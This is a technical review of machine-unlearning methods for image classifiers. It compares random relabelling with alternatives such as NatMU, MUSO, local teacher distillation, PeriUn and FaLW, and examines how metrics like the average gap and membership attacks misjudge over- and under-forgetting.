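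After half of the nines were deleted with random labels, the model still recognised 90.3% of them, yet the attack classed practically all of them as images the model had never trained on. This would make sense if random labels lowered the model's confidence without changing most of its answers. Fine-tuning on the retain set, which uses no wrong labels, gave a similar forget accuracy on the couches (79.0%, compared with 73.2% for random labels), but the attack classed only 28.6% of them as non-members, compared with 84.9% for random labels. The wrong labels are the obvious reason for the difference, although the two methods' learning rates were also tuned separately.

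The reason forget accuracy stayed so high is less clear. Random labels reduced it to zero in He and colleagues' 20-epoch test on CIFAR-100, and these couch runs also lasted 20 epochs. Dolgova and Stich even chose the setting with the lowest forget accuracy among those that kept enough accuracy on the retained data. The retained couches are also a weak explanation, because He and colleagues kept about 99% of every class and forget accuracy still fell to zero.

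The size of the network is a more plausible explanation. A ResNet-56 for CIFAR has fewer than a million weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet18, so it has less capacity to memorise exceptions. After random labelling, it classified only 94.6% of the retain set correctly, which suggests that it could not easily fit all of its labels. If so, the limits on retained accuracy would have ruled out the stronger settings that might have lowered forget accuracy.

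On SVHN, the gap was +15.4 points with half of the nines deleted and −15.0 with 90% deleted. With 90% deleted, few correctly labelled nines remain to counter the wrong labels, which would explain the over-forgetting. For the couches, however, the gap rose from +25.8 points with half deleted to +29.3 with 90% deleted.

### What the average gap hides

The average gap is a poor summary of results like these because it uses absolute values, which remove the sign. For random labels, Yu and colleagues report similar average gaps of 3.69 on Tiny-ImageNet and 4.13 on CIFAR-10, but the method over-forgot on Tiny-ImageNet and under-forgot on CIFAR-10. SalUn's average gap stays between 1.19 and 2.29 throughout the imbalance test and doesn't show where the sign changes.

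Because the average gap uses absolute values, it combines errors in opposite directions in Dolgova and Stich's tests. For couches, random labelling was off by 25.8 points on forget accuracy, which indicates under-forgetting, and by 13.6 points on membership, which indicates over-forgetting. With smaller errors on the retain and test sets, the average gap was 12.2. For apples, the forget accuracy error was only 9.1 points, but the membership error was 58.7 and the average gap rose to 19.4. Judged by the average gap alone, the method handled couches better, but this is true only of membership, not of forget accuracy.

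The second reason applies even to a signed gap. Forget accuracy is already an average over images, so opposite errors on different images can cancel before anyone takes an absolute value, as in the example with 500 images. To avoid this, researchers can compare the models image by image. If $\Delta_i$ is the unlearned model's true-class probability on forget image $i$ minus the retrained model's, then for $n$ images

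$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Delta_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(\Delta_i, 0) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \max(-\Delta_i, 0)$$

The first term on the right measures under-forgetting and the second measures over-forgetting. If we use accuracy instead of probability and the two groups instead of single images, both terms equal 8 points in the 500-image example and the left-hand side is zero. Papers that report only the left-hand side would show a perfect match. The two terms also need a baseline, because two models retrained from different random starting weights will disagree on some images.

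Tuning makes the gap in forget accuracy harder to interpret, because a small gap may mean only that the developer tuned for it. Adjusting the learning rate changes forget accuracy, retain accuracy, test accuracy and confidence together. A developer can usually find a learning rate at which forget accuracy equals the retrained model's, but the other metrics may not match at that setting. In He and colleagues' tuned runs, the remaining error was mostly in confidence. In other cases it is in test and retain accuracy. With half of Tiny-ImageNet deleted, SalUn's forget accuracy was within 2.11 points of the retrained model's, but its test accuracy was 4.40 points lower and its retain accuracy 2.78 points lower.

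### Random labels after heavy tuning

Cadet and colleagues show that the gap can be small when every method is tuned thoroughly. They deleted a random 10% of the data in nine combinations of dataset and network, and trained ten original models for each combination from different random starting weights. They tuned every method with three searches of 100 trials, using the retrained model's accuracies as the target. Their version of random labelling, successive random labels, redraws each label from all classes. The table gives forget accuracy in percent, leaving out two tests on MNIST where every entry would be 99 or 100.

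| Dataset and network | Retrained | Successive random labels | SalUn | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 87 | 93 | 90 | 87 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet18 | 55 | 55 | 49 | 68 |
| FashionMNIST, ResNet18 | 93 | 97 | 97 | 96 |
| UTKFace, ResNet18 | 75 | 80 | 79 | 74 |
| CIFAR-10, TinyViT | 89 | 88 | 89 | 91 |
| CIFAR-100, TinyViT | 60 | 57 | 58 | 66 |
| FashionMNIST, TinyViT | 93 | 94 | 94 | 94 |

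FashionMNIST contains small pictures of clothing, UTKFace contains photographs of faces, and TinyViT is a small vision transformer. For successive random labels, the gap ranges from −3 to +6 points, and under-forgetting is slightly more common than over-forgetting. Bad Teacher under-forgot by 13 points on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet18. The same family of methods produced gaps of 15 points or more in the other two benchmarks, so the size of a reported gap depends heavily on how the researchers chose the settings. A developer with no retrained model to tune against should not expect gaps as small as those in this table.

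Successive random labels were a middling method overall. The benchmark's first ranking uses retention deviation, which divides the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's on each of the retain, forget and test sets, then adds up the three ratios' distances from 1. Like the average gap, it ignores direction, so ratios of 1.06 and 0.94 count as equally bad. Successive random labels ranked fifth on this measure, although eight of the 18 methods were ahead of them, because tied methods share a rank. Plain fine-tuning on the retain set shared first place.

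The second ranking measures how well the model resists a membership attack. For each unlearned model, the attacker fits a logistic regression to separate forget images from test images by their loss. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing. The attack's accuracy was 73% for the original ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, and between 49% and 51% for successive random labels in all nine combinations. The method ranked fourth here, again behind eight others, mostly because many methods did almost equally well.

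This result seems to conflict with the confidence collapse that He and colleagues found, which could plausibly have let an attacker be right about 74% of the time. The heavier tuning, or labels that are sometimes correct, may have prevented the collapse, or this attack may have been unable to detect it. When the two groups are equally large and have the same average loss, a logistic regression with the loss as its only input does no better than guessing. For example, if half of the test images have a loss near 0 and half have a loss near 4, while every forget image has a loss near 2, the averages match and the regression fails, but classifying every image with a loss above 1 as forgotten would be right 75% of the time. High-confidence answers on test images and low-confidence answers on forget images would produce roughly this pattern.

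The benchmark also shows why an attack's performance on the retrained model matters. The attack correctly identified the same 10% of the CIFAR-100 forget images on all ten retrained ResNet18 models, although none of them had been trained on the forget set. Random guessing would do this for about one image in a thousand. Some images evidently have losses that look typical of the forget set whether or not a model has unlearned them.

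Cadet and colleagues ran U-LiRA, a per-example attack that takes this into account, on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10. They trained models on 64 splits of the data and divided each split into retain and forget sets in ten ways, which gave 640 unlearned models per method. They also repeated the search for settings 32 times. They conclude that two methods resist the attack: Convolution Transpose, which transposes the weights of convolutional layers, and Masked Small Gradients, which uses gradients from both sets to decide which weights to change. Neither trains on random labels. They give no attack accuracy for successive random labels in the text, so it is unclear whether that method's good score against the simpler attack would hold against U-LiRA. Attack accuracy alone also would not show whether the method forgets too much or too little.

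### More scenarios and borrowed settings

By contrast, *MUBox* (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) evaluates 23 methods, including Amnesiac, Bad Teacher and SalUn, with the settings from each method's original paper. This is closer to what a developer without a retrained model would do, and it tests whether published settings work for new deletion requests. Even prominent methods, including winners of an unlearning competition, performed inconsistently across scenarios. For relabelling, He and colleagues had found the same when they reused settings from a 10% deletion on a 1% deletion.

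Two of the six scenarios in the benchmark are relevant to over-forgetting. In one, the forget set contains the images on which the original model has the lowest loss, and in the other, the images on which it has the highest. Low-loss images tend to be typical of their class, so a retrained model should recognise nearly all of them, and training on wrong labels can push accuracy furthest below the retrained model's. High-loss images tend to be unusual or ambiguous, and a retrained model will get many of them wrong. The same relabelling procedure could therefore over-forget the low-loss set and under-forget the high-loss set. A score on a random subset averages over both kinds of image.

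Li and colleagues use five versions of the membership attack, based on whether the prediction is correct, the confidence in the correct class, the entropy, a modified entropy that accounts for the correct label, and the full list of probabilities. This is better than using one attack, because a method can match the retrained model on correctness and still differ on entropy. But they score each attack by the share of forget images it classes as unseen, and expect a higher share when unlearning works. By that rule, random labelling would score better than retraining in all nine of Dolgova and Stich's tests. The comparison is informative only if the target is the retrained model's score.

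A review of 49 papers on unlearning for image classifiers, published between 2019 and 2024, found code for only 28, of which 12 came with complete instructions for running it. Missing code and instructions make it difficult to find out why one paper's random-label baseline is 34 points too low and another's is 26 points too high, because the cause may be a learning rate or how the code draws its labels.

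### How far the evidence reaches

All four benchmarks test image classifiers, mostly small models on small images, and Cadet and colleagues warn against extending their results to other kinds of data. Cheng and colleagues tested a toxicity classifier on text, but they compared it with the original model rather than a retrained one. Cadet and colleagues also studied only one deletion size, only random forget sets and only a single deletion request. A company that unlearns a few customers' data every month would run relabelling repeatedly on the same model, and these benchmarks do not show whether the errors would accumulate or cancel.

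The mechanism should also apply to language models that generate text, because they too use softmax and cross-entropy. Training on a replacement answer lowers the probability of the original one, with no natural stopping point. How far this probability can fall below that of a model retrained without the deleted documents depends on what the remaining documents contain. If a private telephone number appears in only one document, a model retrained without that document will give the number almost no probability, so over-forgetting is hardly possible. But if hundreds of other documents mention the same fact, such as a politician's place of birth, the retrained model will still give it a high probability, and training on a replacement answer could push its probability far too low. The size and direction of the gap in language models can't be inferred from results for image classifiers. To measure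 it, researchers would have to retrain a language model without the deleted documents and compare the probabilities that the retrained and unlearned models give to the original answers.

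## Replacing random labels with better targets

The ideal label for a forget example is the retrained model's prediction, which is unavailable without retraining. The original model's predictions are available, but they are too confident because the model trained on these examples, and copying them would remove nothing. A useful substitute has to estimate what a model trained only on the retain data would predict for each deleted image.

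### The nearest wrong class

The simplest change is to pick a wrong label that resembles the right one. Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Machine Unlearning for Quantized Neural Networks via Adaptive Gradient Reweighting*, call this rule Similar Labels. They designed it for quantized networks, which store each weight in a few bits so that they can run on small devices. For a forget example with correct class $c$, the rule picks the wrong class whose current probability is closest to the true class's:

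$$k = \arg\min_{j \ne c} |p_j - p_c|$$

The developer recomputes this label at every epoch. At the start, the true class has nearly all the probability, so the nearest class is the model's second choice, and a picture of a cat might get "dog" but not "car". If the model later gives 0.65 to "dog", 0.30 to "cat" and 0.03 to "deer", the label changes to "deer", which is now closer in probability to "cat" than "dog" is.

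This makes the label more plausible, but the target for the true class is still zero, so training can push the true-class probability below the retrained model's level. In the earlier ten-class example, the retrained model gives "dog" a probability of 0.15, while the new label sets the target for "dog" to 1.

Tong and colleagues' theoretical argument is hard to accept. They reason that if two classes have similar probabilities, the gradients for the two labels point in nearly the same direction. But when two classes each have probability 0.5, the logit gradients of $\log p_c$ and $\log p_k$ are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which are exactly opposite. The two probabilities also aren't similar for a well-learned image.

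The experiments give the rule some support. Tong and colleagues deleted a random 10% of CIFAR-100 from a ResNet18 with four-bit weights and activations. Their full method also gives less weight in the loss to whichever of the two datasets produces the larger gradients. All figures in the table are percentages except the average gap, which is in percentage points. A higher membership score means more forgetting.

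| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | Test accuracy | Membership score | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 74.76 | 99.98 | 72.43 | 56.36 | 0 |
| Random labels | 68.51 | 98.91 | 69.47 | 85.62 | 9.89 |
| Similar Labels | 69.84 | 92.08 | 68.62 | 58.00 | 4.57 |
| Random labels, reweighted | 73.67 | 96.46 | 65.91 | 51.09 | 4.10 |
| Similar Labels, reweighted | 75.71 | 97.89 | 67.27 | 52.11 | 3.11 |

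Similar Labels alone more than halved the average gap, but all of the improvement came from the membership score and a small gain in forget accuracy. The model still over-forgot by 4.92 points, and its retain accuracy was 6.83 points lower than with random labels. Random labels with reweighting did slightly better overall than Similar Labels without it. Once the loss was reweighted, switching from random labels to Similar Labels reduced the average gap by only about one point.

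### Blending in evidence for the new label

NatMU also uses plausible wrong classes, but it changes the picture so that something in it supports the new label. He and colleagues construct the training data as follows:

1. For each forget image, rank the wrong classes by the original model's probabilities and take the top four.
2. Pick one retain image from each of these classes.
3. Blend each retain image $x_r$ with the forget image $x_f$, pixel by pixel, and give the result the retain image's label.
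4. Fine-tune the original model on the retain set and all the blends.

The blend is

$$x = m \odot x_f + (1-m) \odot x_r$$

where the mask $m$ gives the forget image's share of each pixel. In the first mask, this share rises from 0 at the left and right edges to 1 in the centre. The second mask is the reverse, and the other two are the same pair rotated by 90 degrees. Between them, the four blends cover the whole forget image, but each contains only part of it. A single setting, usually between −0.1 and 0.1, shifts every share up or down, and harder datasets generally need more of the forget image.

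The complete forget image never appears in training, so the developer never assigns it a label. The model learns to predict the retain image's class despite the forget image's content. He et al. illustrate this with maps of the pixels that most influence a prediction. In a blend of a bird and a butterfly, the most influential pixels were on the bird's wings before unlearning and on the butterfly afterward.

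With 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, NatMU had a membership gap of 13.52 points, compared with 47.92 for Amnesiac, at nearly the same forget accuracy. Its average gap was 4.73, compared with 16.10 for Amnesiac. NatMU therefore prevents most of the confidence collapse, though its predictions on the deleted images are still less confident than the retrained model's.

He and colleagues' tests without retain content show that blending is only part of the reason. The table adds two datasets to the CIFAR-100 results and gives forget accuracy in percent after deleting 1% of each dataset. "Complete images" and "masked images" are forget images alone, with the same four labels.

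| Dataset | Retrained | Complete images | Masked images | NatMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.80 | 27.76 | 86.64 | 93.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.32 | 1.16 | 58.00 | 75.08 |
| TinyImageNet | 68.00 | 4.50 | 44.34 | 68.68 |

Masking alone accounts for 62% to 90% of NatMU's improvement over using complete images. A label that the network memorises for part of a picture evidently transfers only partly to the whole. The retain content supplies the rest of the improvement, which is a large share on TinyImageNet. If He and colleagues tuned the settings only for the full method, these comparisons are biased towards it.

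The comparison with Amnesiac has a similar weakness. He et al. used weight decay and randomly cropped and flipped the retain images when training NatMU. They did neither for the relabelling baselines, because augmentation sometimes lowered the baselines' test accuracy sharply. Some of NatMU's advantage could come from this difference.

### Computing labels from projected features

MUSO calculates a label for each forget image instead of choosing one. In a linear model with fixed features, its formula gives exactly the retrained model's outputs. To apply it to a deep network, Yang and colleagues treat everything before the last layer as the feature map and the last layer as the linear model. Training changes the features, so they recompute the labels as it proceeds. In the notation of the linear analysis, the labels are

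$$\tilde{y}_f = Z_f^\top\big(w_0 + \Pi_r(w_o - w_0)\big) + \big(Z_f^\top w_o - y_f\big)$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_o$ are the last layer's weights before and after the original training. The first term is the linear formula, computed with the current features. The second term corrects for the change in features in a deep network. It is zero in the linear model, where the original weights fit the labels exactly.

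Each round of the algorithm draws a sample of the retain set, runs the sample and the forget images through the network to get their features, estimates the projection $\Pi_r$, computes the labels and takes a training step. Sampling is necessary because computing the exact projection for 49,500 retain images requires inverting a matrix of about 2.45 billion entries. Yang and colleagues sample 20% of the retain images (10% for TinyImageNet) and rearrange the calculation so that the matrix to invert has only as many rows as the network has features.

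The results depend heavily on what the developer deletes. Each cell in the table gives forget accuracy followed by the percentage of forget images that the attack classified as members. The first two rows are sub-class deletions.

| Deleted | Retrained | Amnesiac | MUSO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20, rocket | 2.60 / 21.36 | 2.60 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 20.84 |
| CIFAR-20, cattle | 47.80 / 26.64 | 38.40 / 0.00 | 52.40 / 25.14 |
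| CIFAR-100, 1% | 75.28 / 55.44 | 75.68 / 10.28 | 76.20 / 19.72 |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | 74.68 / 54.59 | 75.95 / 4.02 | 73.09 / 18.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1% | 66.63 / 42.63 | 64.50 / 1.50 | 66.85 / 9.35 |

MUSO almost reproduces the retrained model's membership rate on sub-classes, but recovers only a small part of the lost confidence on random subsets. With 1% of CIFAR-100 deleted, NatMU came much closer to the retrained model in a very similar test, at 41.72%. With 10% deleted, MUSO's test accuracy was 5.39 points below the retrained model's, compared with 2.74 points for Amnesiac.

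The linear theory suggests a reason. Its theorem needs more features than training examples, but a ResNet18 has only 512 features before its last layer. Tens of thousands of retain images can span all 512 dimensions, in which case the projection changes nothing and the linear part of the formula returns the original last layer's output. Yang and colleagues note the same limiting case for the linear model. The memory of individual images is presumably in the earlier layers, which the formula takes as given. A whole sub-class may have more directions of its own in the feature space than a random sample does, which would fit the better results on rockets and cattle.

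### A teacher trained on retained neighbours

Local Teacher Distillation estimates the retrained model's predictions by retraining on a small scale. Dolgova and Stich train a small network on the retained images closest to the forget set and use its predictions as soft labels. Their projection analysis motivates the choice of neighbours, since close examples leave less of the forget set's features unexplained. The procedure has five steps:

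1. Compute every image's representation in the original model, scale each to length 1, and average those of the forget set.
2. Select the $k$ retained images most similar to this average.
3. Train a small network, the teacher, from scratch on these images with their true labels. In the main experiments it is a ResNet-8, while the model to be unlearned is a ResNet-56.
4. Run the teacher on the forget images, keep its three highest probabilities for each and rescale them to add up to one.
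5. Fine-tune the original model on the retain set with true labels and on the forget set with the teacher's probabilities.

The teacher's predictions depend on the number of neighbours, $k$. If all the neighbours are couches, the teacher will label everything a couch. If there are too many, less relevant images dilute the local structure. Dolgova and Stich found that as $k$ grows, the teacher's accuracy on the forget set falls, levels off and then falls again, and they choose $k$ from the flat stretch. They set all the method's parameters without using the retrained model, so their results are more relevant to a developer than those of methods tuned to match that model.

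After half of the couch images were deleted, the average gap from the retrained model was 2.4 points with the local teacher and 12.2 with random labels. The model trained with the local teacher had a forget accuracy 6.0 points higher than the retrained model's and a membership score 1.9 points lower. It scored 97.4% on the retained couch images, so the local teacher avoided most of the damage that random labels did to them.

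The table extends the comparison to the five other classes, with half of each class deleted. Accuracies are in percent, and "new images" are test images of the affected class.

| Class | Forget accuracy: retrained / local teacher | New images: retrained / random labels / local teacher | Average gap: random labels / local teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Couch | 47.4 / 53.4 | 49.6 / 50.2 / 43.0 | 12.2 / 2.4 |
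| Oak tree | 61.1 / 54.2 | 57.3 / 47.8 / 44.4 | 11.4 / 6.2 |
| Apple | 79.3 / 74.4 | 82.0 / 78.4 / 74.4 | 19.4 / 5.0 |
| Hamster | 72.7 / 78.7 | 72.7 / 63.6 / 67.2 | 16.6 / 2.0 |
| Road | 86.1 / 80.6 | 88.0 / 83.4 / 83.4 | 18.5 / 3.5 |
| Shark | 54.9 / 49.5 | 43.3 / 39.2 / 30.8 | 11.5 / 3.1 |

The average gap is lower with the local teacher for every class, but it still over-forgets in four of the six, by about 5 to 7 points. It also leaves some collateral forgetting on unseen images of the affected class. Accuracy on these images is below the retrained model's for all six classes, and for four classes it is also below the accuracy with random labels. Random labels may look better here partly because the model trained with them still benefits from deleted images it has not fully forgotten.

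The method also works less well when few neighbours of the same class remain. After 90% of the couches were deleted, its accuracy on the 50 that remained in training was 75.6%, compared with 98.8% for the retrained model and 68.0% for random labels. Its average gap was 2.7 points, barely better than the 2.9 for Influence Unlearning, which estimates each example's effect on the weights. But the average gap does not include accuracy on the retained couches, which was only 17.6% for Influence Unlearning.

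### What makes a teacher useful

Dolgova and Stich varied the teacher to find out which part of the procedure matters. In every test they deleted half the couches, and the figures are the percentages of deleted couches that each model classified correctly. The retrained model classified 47.4% correctly.

| Source of the labels | Teacher | Model after unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 trained on closest retained images | 47.9 | 53.4 |
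| ResNet-8 trained on random retained images | 0.3 | 20.0 |
| ResNet-8 trained on most distant retained images | 0.0 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-56 trained on closest retained images | 42.6 | 53.3 |
| Small network on the original model's features | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| Labels of the 500 nearest retained images | – | 83.3 |
| Labels of the 1,000 nearest retained images | – | 67.1 |

Soft labels alone do not prevent over-forgetting. The model ended 27.4 points below the retrained model when the teacher was trained on random images, and 31.5 points below when it was trained on distant ones. A random thousand of the retained images would include about five couches, so the teacher hardly learns what a couch looks like and gives that class almost no probability, which makes its soft labels wrong too. Overall retain and test accuracy hardly differed between the three ResNet-8 teachers, so those metrics would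 not have revealed the problem.

The network trained on the original model's features had the opposite problem. Its labels preserved almost everything the developer wanted to remove, because its features came from a model that had trained on the deleted couches, even though the network itself had not. A teacher therefore has to learn its own features from retained images.

Using the neighbours' labels directly as targets also left forget accuracy too high. A count of nearby couches and beds describes only the neighbourhood, whereas a teacher can distinguish a deleted couch that looks like a bed from one that is clearly a couch. The teacher's size and training accuracy mattered much less, though Dolgova and Stich varied the accuracy from 30% to 99%.

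The teacher's labels should also make it matter less when training stops, because they are close to the retrained model's predictions. Dolgova and Stich's curves are consistent with this. Forget accuracy drops in the first few epochs and then stays stable, whereas random-label training can push it to zero.

All of these tests delete part of a single class, where one average representation describes the forget set reasonably well. A random 1% of CIFAR-100 contains images from every class, so it has no single neighbourhood. Dolgova and Stich suggest grouping such images into clusters or training several teachers. But the combined neighbourhoods could cover much of the retain set, and training on them would then save less computation over retraining.

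### Relabelling only the uncertain images

In *PeriUn* (2026), Yoo, Han and colleagues keep the random labels but apply them to fewer images. They compared original and retrained models and found that the images a retrained model gets wrong tend to be those on which the original model was least confident. The retrained model still classifies most of the other images correctly. PeriUn therefore ranks the forget images by the original model's highest probability, passes the lowest fraction $\alpha$ to an existing unlearning method, and ignores the rest.

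Yoo and colleagues report the Tug-of-War score (ToW), a product that Zhao and colleagues used to combine the differences in accuracy from the retrained model on the forget, retain and test sets. They multiply it by 100, so a perfect match with the retrained model scores 100. On TinyImageNet with a VGG16 network, SalUn's accuracy was 24.26 points below the retrained model's on the forget set, 0.01 below on the retain set and 2.28 below on the test set. Its score was $100 \times 0.7574 \times 0.9999 \times 0.9772$, or about 74. Adding PeriUn raised the score to 96 because SalUn no longer over-forgot.

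The table gives results for all four settings, each with 3,000 random images deleted. The membership score appears to be the percentage of forget images that the attack classifies as non-members, since it stays low for methods that barely forget.

| Setting | Forget accuracy: retrained / SalUn / with PeriUn | ToW: SalUn / with PeriUn | Membership score: retrained / SalUn / with PeriUn | Best $\alpha$ tested |
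|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 92.55 / 94.36 / 93.92 | 96.77 / 97.92 | 14.75 / 23.28 / 12.02 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet50 | 76.15 / 73.20 / 76.22 | 94.58 / 97.78 | 46.07 / 91.79 / 33.84 | 0.3 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet18 | 64.21 / 55.41 / 64.08 | 89.39 / 97.55 | 63.24 / 96.42 / 50.90 | 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG16 | 59.90 / 35.64 / 62.94 | 74.01 / 96.05 | 61.37 / 81.73 / 49.75 | 0.5 |

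The reported 8.7-point reduction in the membership gap is also for VGG16 on TinyImageNet, where PeriUn reduced SalUn's gap from 20.36 to 11.62. PeriUn's lead over the best competing method, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, was only 1.2 points. That method had a smaller membership gap than PeriUn in two of the four settings.

PeriUn also raised the Tug-of-War score of plain random labelling by 13 to 36 points. It added at most 3.3 points to the two methods that use gradient ascent, and sometimes lowered their scores slightly. This fits the explanation that random labels needlessly reduce accuracy on images that a retrained model would still recognise.

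The retrained model misclassified about 7%, 24%, 36% and 40% of the forget images in the four settings. In each case, the best fraction $\alpha$ was the smallest tested value above that error rate. Since test error approximates this rate for random subsets, a developer could use it to choose a reasonable $\alpha$ without retraining. On CIFAR-100, setting $\alpha$ to 0.1 instead of 0.3 reduced the score from 97.78 to 84.14, below SalUn's score without PeriUn.

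PeriUn's weakness is that it skips much of the forget set. With $\alpha = 0.5$, half of the 3,000 images receive no unlearning update, and with $\alpha = 0.1$, 2,700 of them do not. The original model is overconfident on images it trained on, and PeriUn does not directly remove that overconfidence for the images it skips. In all four settings, the attack classified fewer forget images as non-members with PeriUn than with the retrained model, which points to under-forgetting. The Tug-of-War score cannot detect this because it uses only accuracy. A model unlearned with PeriUn can match the retrained model's accuracy and still carry traces of the images it was confident about, which is a problem if each person in the forget set has asked for deletion.

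### Retain data and computing time

All of these methods used retain data in the experiments, so the results don't apply to a developer who has already discarded that data. The methods differ in their other requirements.

| Method | What it needs besides the two datasets | Extra computation compared with random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Similar Labels | Nothing | Predictions on the forget set at every epoch |
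| NatMU | Nothing | Four blended images for each forget image |
| MUSO | The last layer's initial weights | Features of a retain sample and a projection in every round |
| Local Teacher Distillation | Nothing | One pass over all the data and a small teacher |
| PeriUn | Nothing | One pass over the forget set |

The extra computation NatMU needs grows with the size of the deletion request. Each epoch has 51,500 images when 1% of CIFAR-100 is deleted and 65,000 when 10% is deleted, compared with 50,000 for Amnesiac. For some of the simpler deletions, He et al. found that three epochs were enough, instead of the usual five.

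MUSO requires the model's random weights from before training. Few developers have a reason to keep these, though they can recreate them if they recorded the random seed and the software still generates the same weights from it. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the projection becomes difficult to compute with millions of retain images.

Dolgova and Stich report the clearest timings. On one data-centre GPU, deleting half of the couches took 154 seconds with random labels, 227 with a local teacher, 361 with SalUn and 1,559 with retraining. The local teacher took about 15% of the retraining time, and random labels took about 10%. On SVHN, where the teacher trained on 4,500 neighbours, the local teacher took 348 seconds, random labels 198 and retraining 2,115.

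## Limiting the forgetting pressure on each example

A developer can also keep the wrong labels but reduce the effect of each image's wrong label once the model treats that image like one it wasn't trained on. FaLW, the method by Yu and colleagues, does this by multiplying the loss on each forget example by a weight between 0 and 2.

### How FaLW sets the weight

The weight depends on how an image's true-class probability compares with those of unseen images of the same class. The developer therefore needs a held-out set of labelled images that the model did not train on. For every batch, training repeats these steps:

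1. Run the current model on the held-out set and compute the mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ of the true-class probability for each class $c$.
2. For each forget example in the batch, convert its true-class probability $p_i$ to a z-score, $z_i = (p_i - \mu_c)/\sigma_c$.
3. Multiply the example's random-label loss by the weight below.
4. Combine this with the ordinary loss on the batch's retain examples and update the model.

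The weight is

$$w_i = 1 + \mathrm{sign}(z_i)\,\tanh(|z_i|)^{1/B_i}$$

As its input grows, tanh rises towards 1, so the weight is close to 2 far above the class mean, exactly 1 at the mean, and close to 0 far below it. $B_i$ adjusts how quickly the weight changes.

Suppose the held-out images of a class have a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.2, and $B_i$ is 1. Under a wrong label, the gradient on the true class's logit is $p_i$, so the weighted gradient is $w_i p_i$.

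| True-class probability | z-score | Weight | Gradient without the weight | Gradient with the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.95 | 1.96 | 0.99 | 1.94 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1.76 | 0.80 | 1.41 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | −1 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | −2 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

At the start, FaLW's weights nearly double the forgetting pressure on a well-learned image. When the image's probability has fallen to 0.6, it already resembles a typical unseen image, but its weight is still 1, so the wrong label keeps lowering its probability. The pressure nearly stops only at about 0.2. FaLW can therefore still lower an image's probability well below the class mean unless the retain examples keep it higher.

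The balance factor $B_i$ makes the weight react faster for classes that are rare in the forget set:

$$B_i = \left(\frac{N_f}{C\,N_{f,c}}\right)^{\tau}$$

Here $N_f$ is the size of the forget set, $N_{f,c}$ is the number of forget examples in the image's class, $C$ is the number of classes and $\tau$ is a setting. With 15,000 deletions over 100 classes and $\tau = 0.2$, $B_i$ is 0.79 for a class with 500 deletions, 1 for a class with 150 and 1.97 for a class with 5. For an image half a standard deviation below the mean, the weights in these classes are 0.63, 0.54 and 0.32. Yu and colleagues got the best results with $\tau$ between 0.1 and 0.2, but they judged this by comparison with a retrained model.

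Updating the mean for every batch requires an extra pass over the held-out set each time, or about 98 passes per epoch on CIFAR-100 at the paper's batch size of 512. But a mean computed only once, before unlearning, would be too high for a class that loses nearly all its images, since the retrained model barely recognises that class. Updating lets the mean fall as wrong labels damage the model's predictions for unseen images of the class, so forgetting can continue. However, the same damage also lowers the mean for classes that the model should still recognise, so the weights fall too late.

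### Results on CIFAR-100

Yu and colleagues deleted 30% of CIFAR-100, spread evenly across classes. In this case, $B_i$ is 1 for every class, so only the z-score has an effect. The figures are percentages, except the average gap, which is in percentage points.

| Metric | Retrained | SalUn | FaLW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | 59.11 | 56.93 | 59.09 |
| Retain accuracy | 99.95 | 99.96 | 99.98 |
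| Test accuracy | 59.74 | 60.60 | 61.38 |
| Membership score | 40.89 | 44.06 | 41.91 |
| Average gap | 0 | 1.55 | 0.68 |

FaLW almost exactly matches the retrained model's forget accuracy. Most of its remaining gap is in test accuracy, which is 1.64 points higher than the retrained model's. This may be because the unlearned model still benefits from what it learned from the deleted images, although SalUn's test accuracy is also slightly high.

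The result holds when the deletions are uneven. At the six other levels of imbalance, FaLW's forget accuracy was within 1.14 points of the retrained model's, and its average gap was always smaller than SalUn's. FaLW's largest error in forget accuracy was on Tiny-ImageNet with 30% deleted, where it under-forgot by 2.37 points and SalUn over-forgot by 4.69.

### Adding the weights to other methods

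Yu and colleagues also added the weights to four existing methods and tested them on deleting 20% of CIFAR-100 with a mild imbalance. The retrained model had a forget accuracy of 62.09% and test accuracy of 62.10%. Each cell gives the result without the weights, then with them.

| Method | Forget accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) | Average gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 47.49 → 62.24 | 61.46 → 66.46 | 5.70 → 1.17 |
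| SalUn | 59.71 → 61.74 | 60.11 → 62.69 | 2.44 → 0.33 |
| SFRon | 65.30 → 62.86 | 66.42 → 62.77 | 2.95 → 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 95.22 → 89.68 | 68.83 → 63.48 | 19.07 → 16.47 |

For this setting, SalUn with the weights has the same figures as FaLW in the main results, so "FaLW" there is apparently SalUn plus the weights.

The random-label method's forget accuracy improved the most, though the starting figure of 47.49% may be a misprint for 57.49%. With the weights, the method's test accuracy was 4.36 points above the retrained model's, about halfway to the 69.98% of plain fine-tuning, which forgot very little. The weighted model probably kept some of the benefit of the deleted images, even though its forget accuracy matched the retrained model's.

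Gradient ascent still under-forgot by more than 27 points. It lowers the true class's logit in proportion to $1-p_c$, which is only 0.01 when $p_c$ is 0.99, and a weight of at most 2 can raise this to only 0.02. Its retain accuracy also fell from 96.66% to 90.63%. The average gap improved anyway because the gains on the other metrics were larger.

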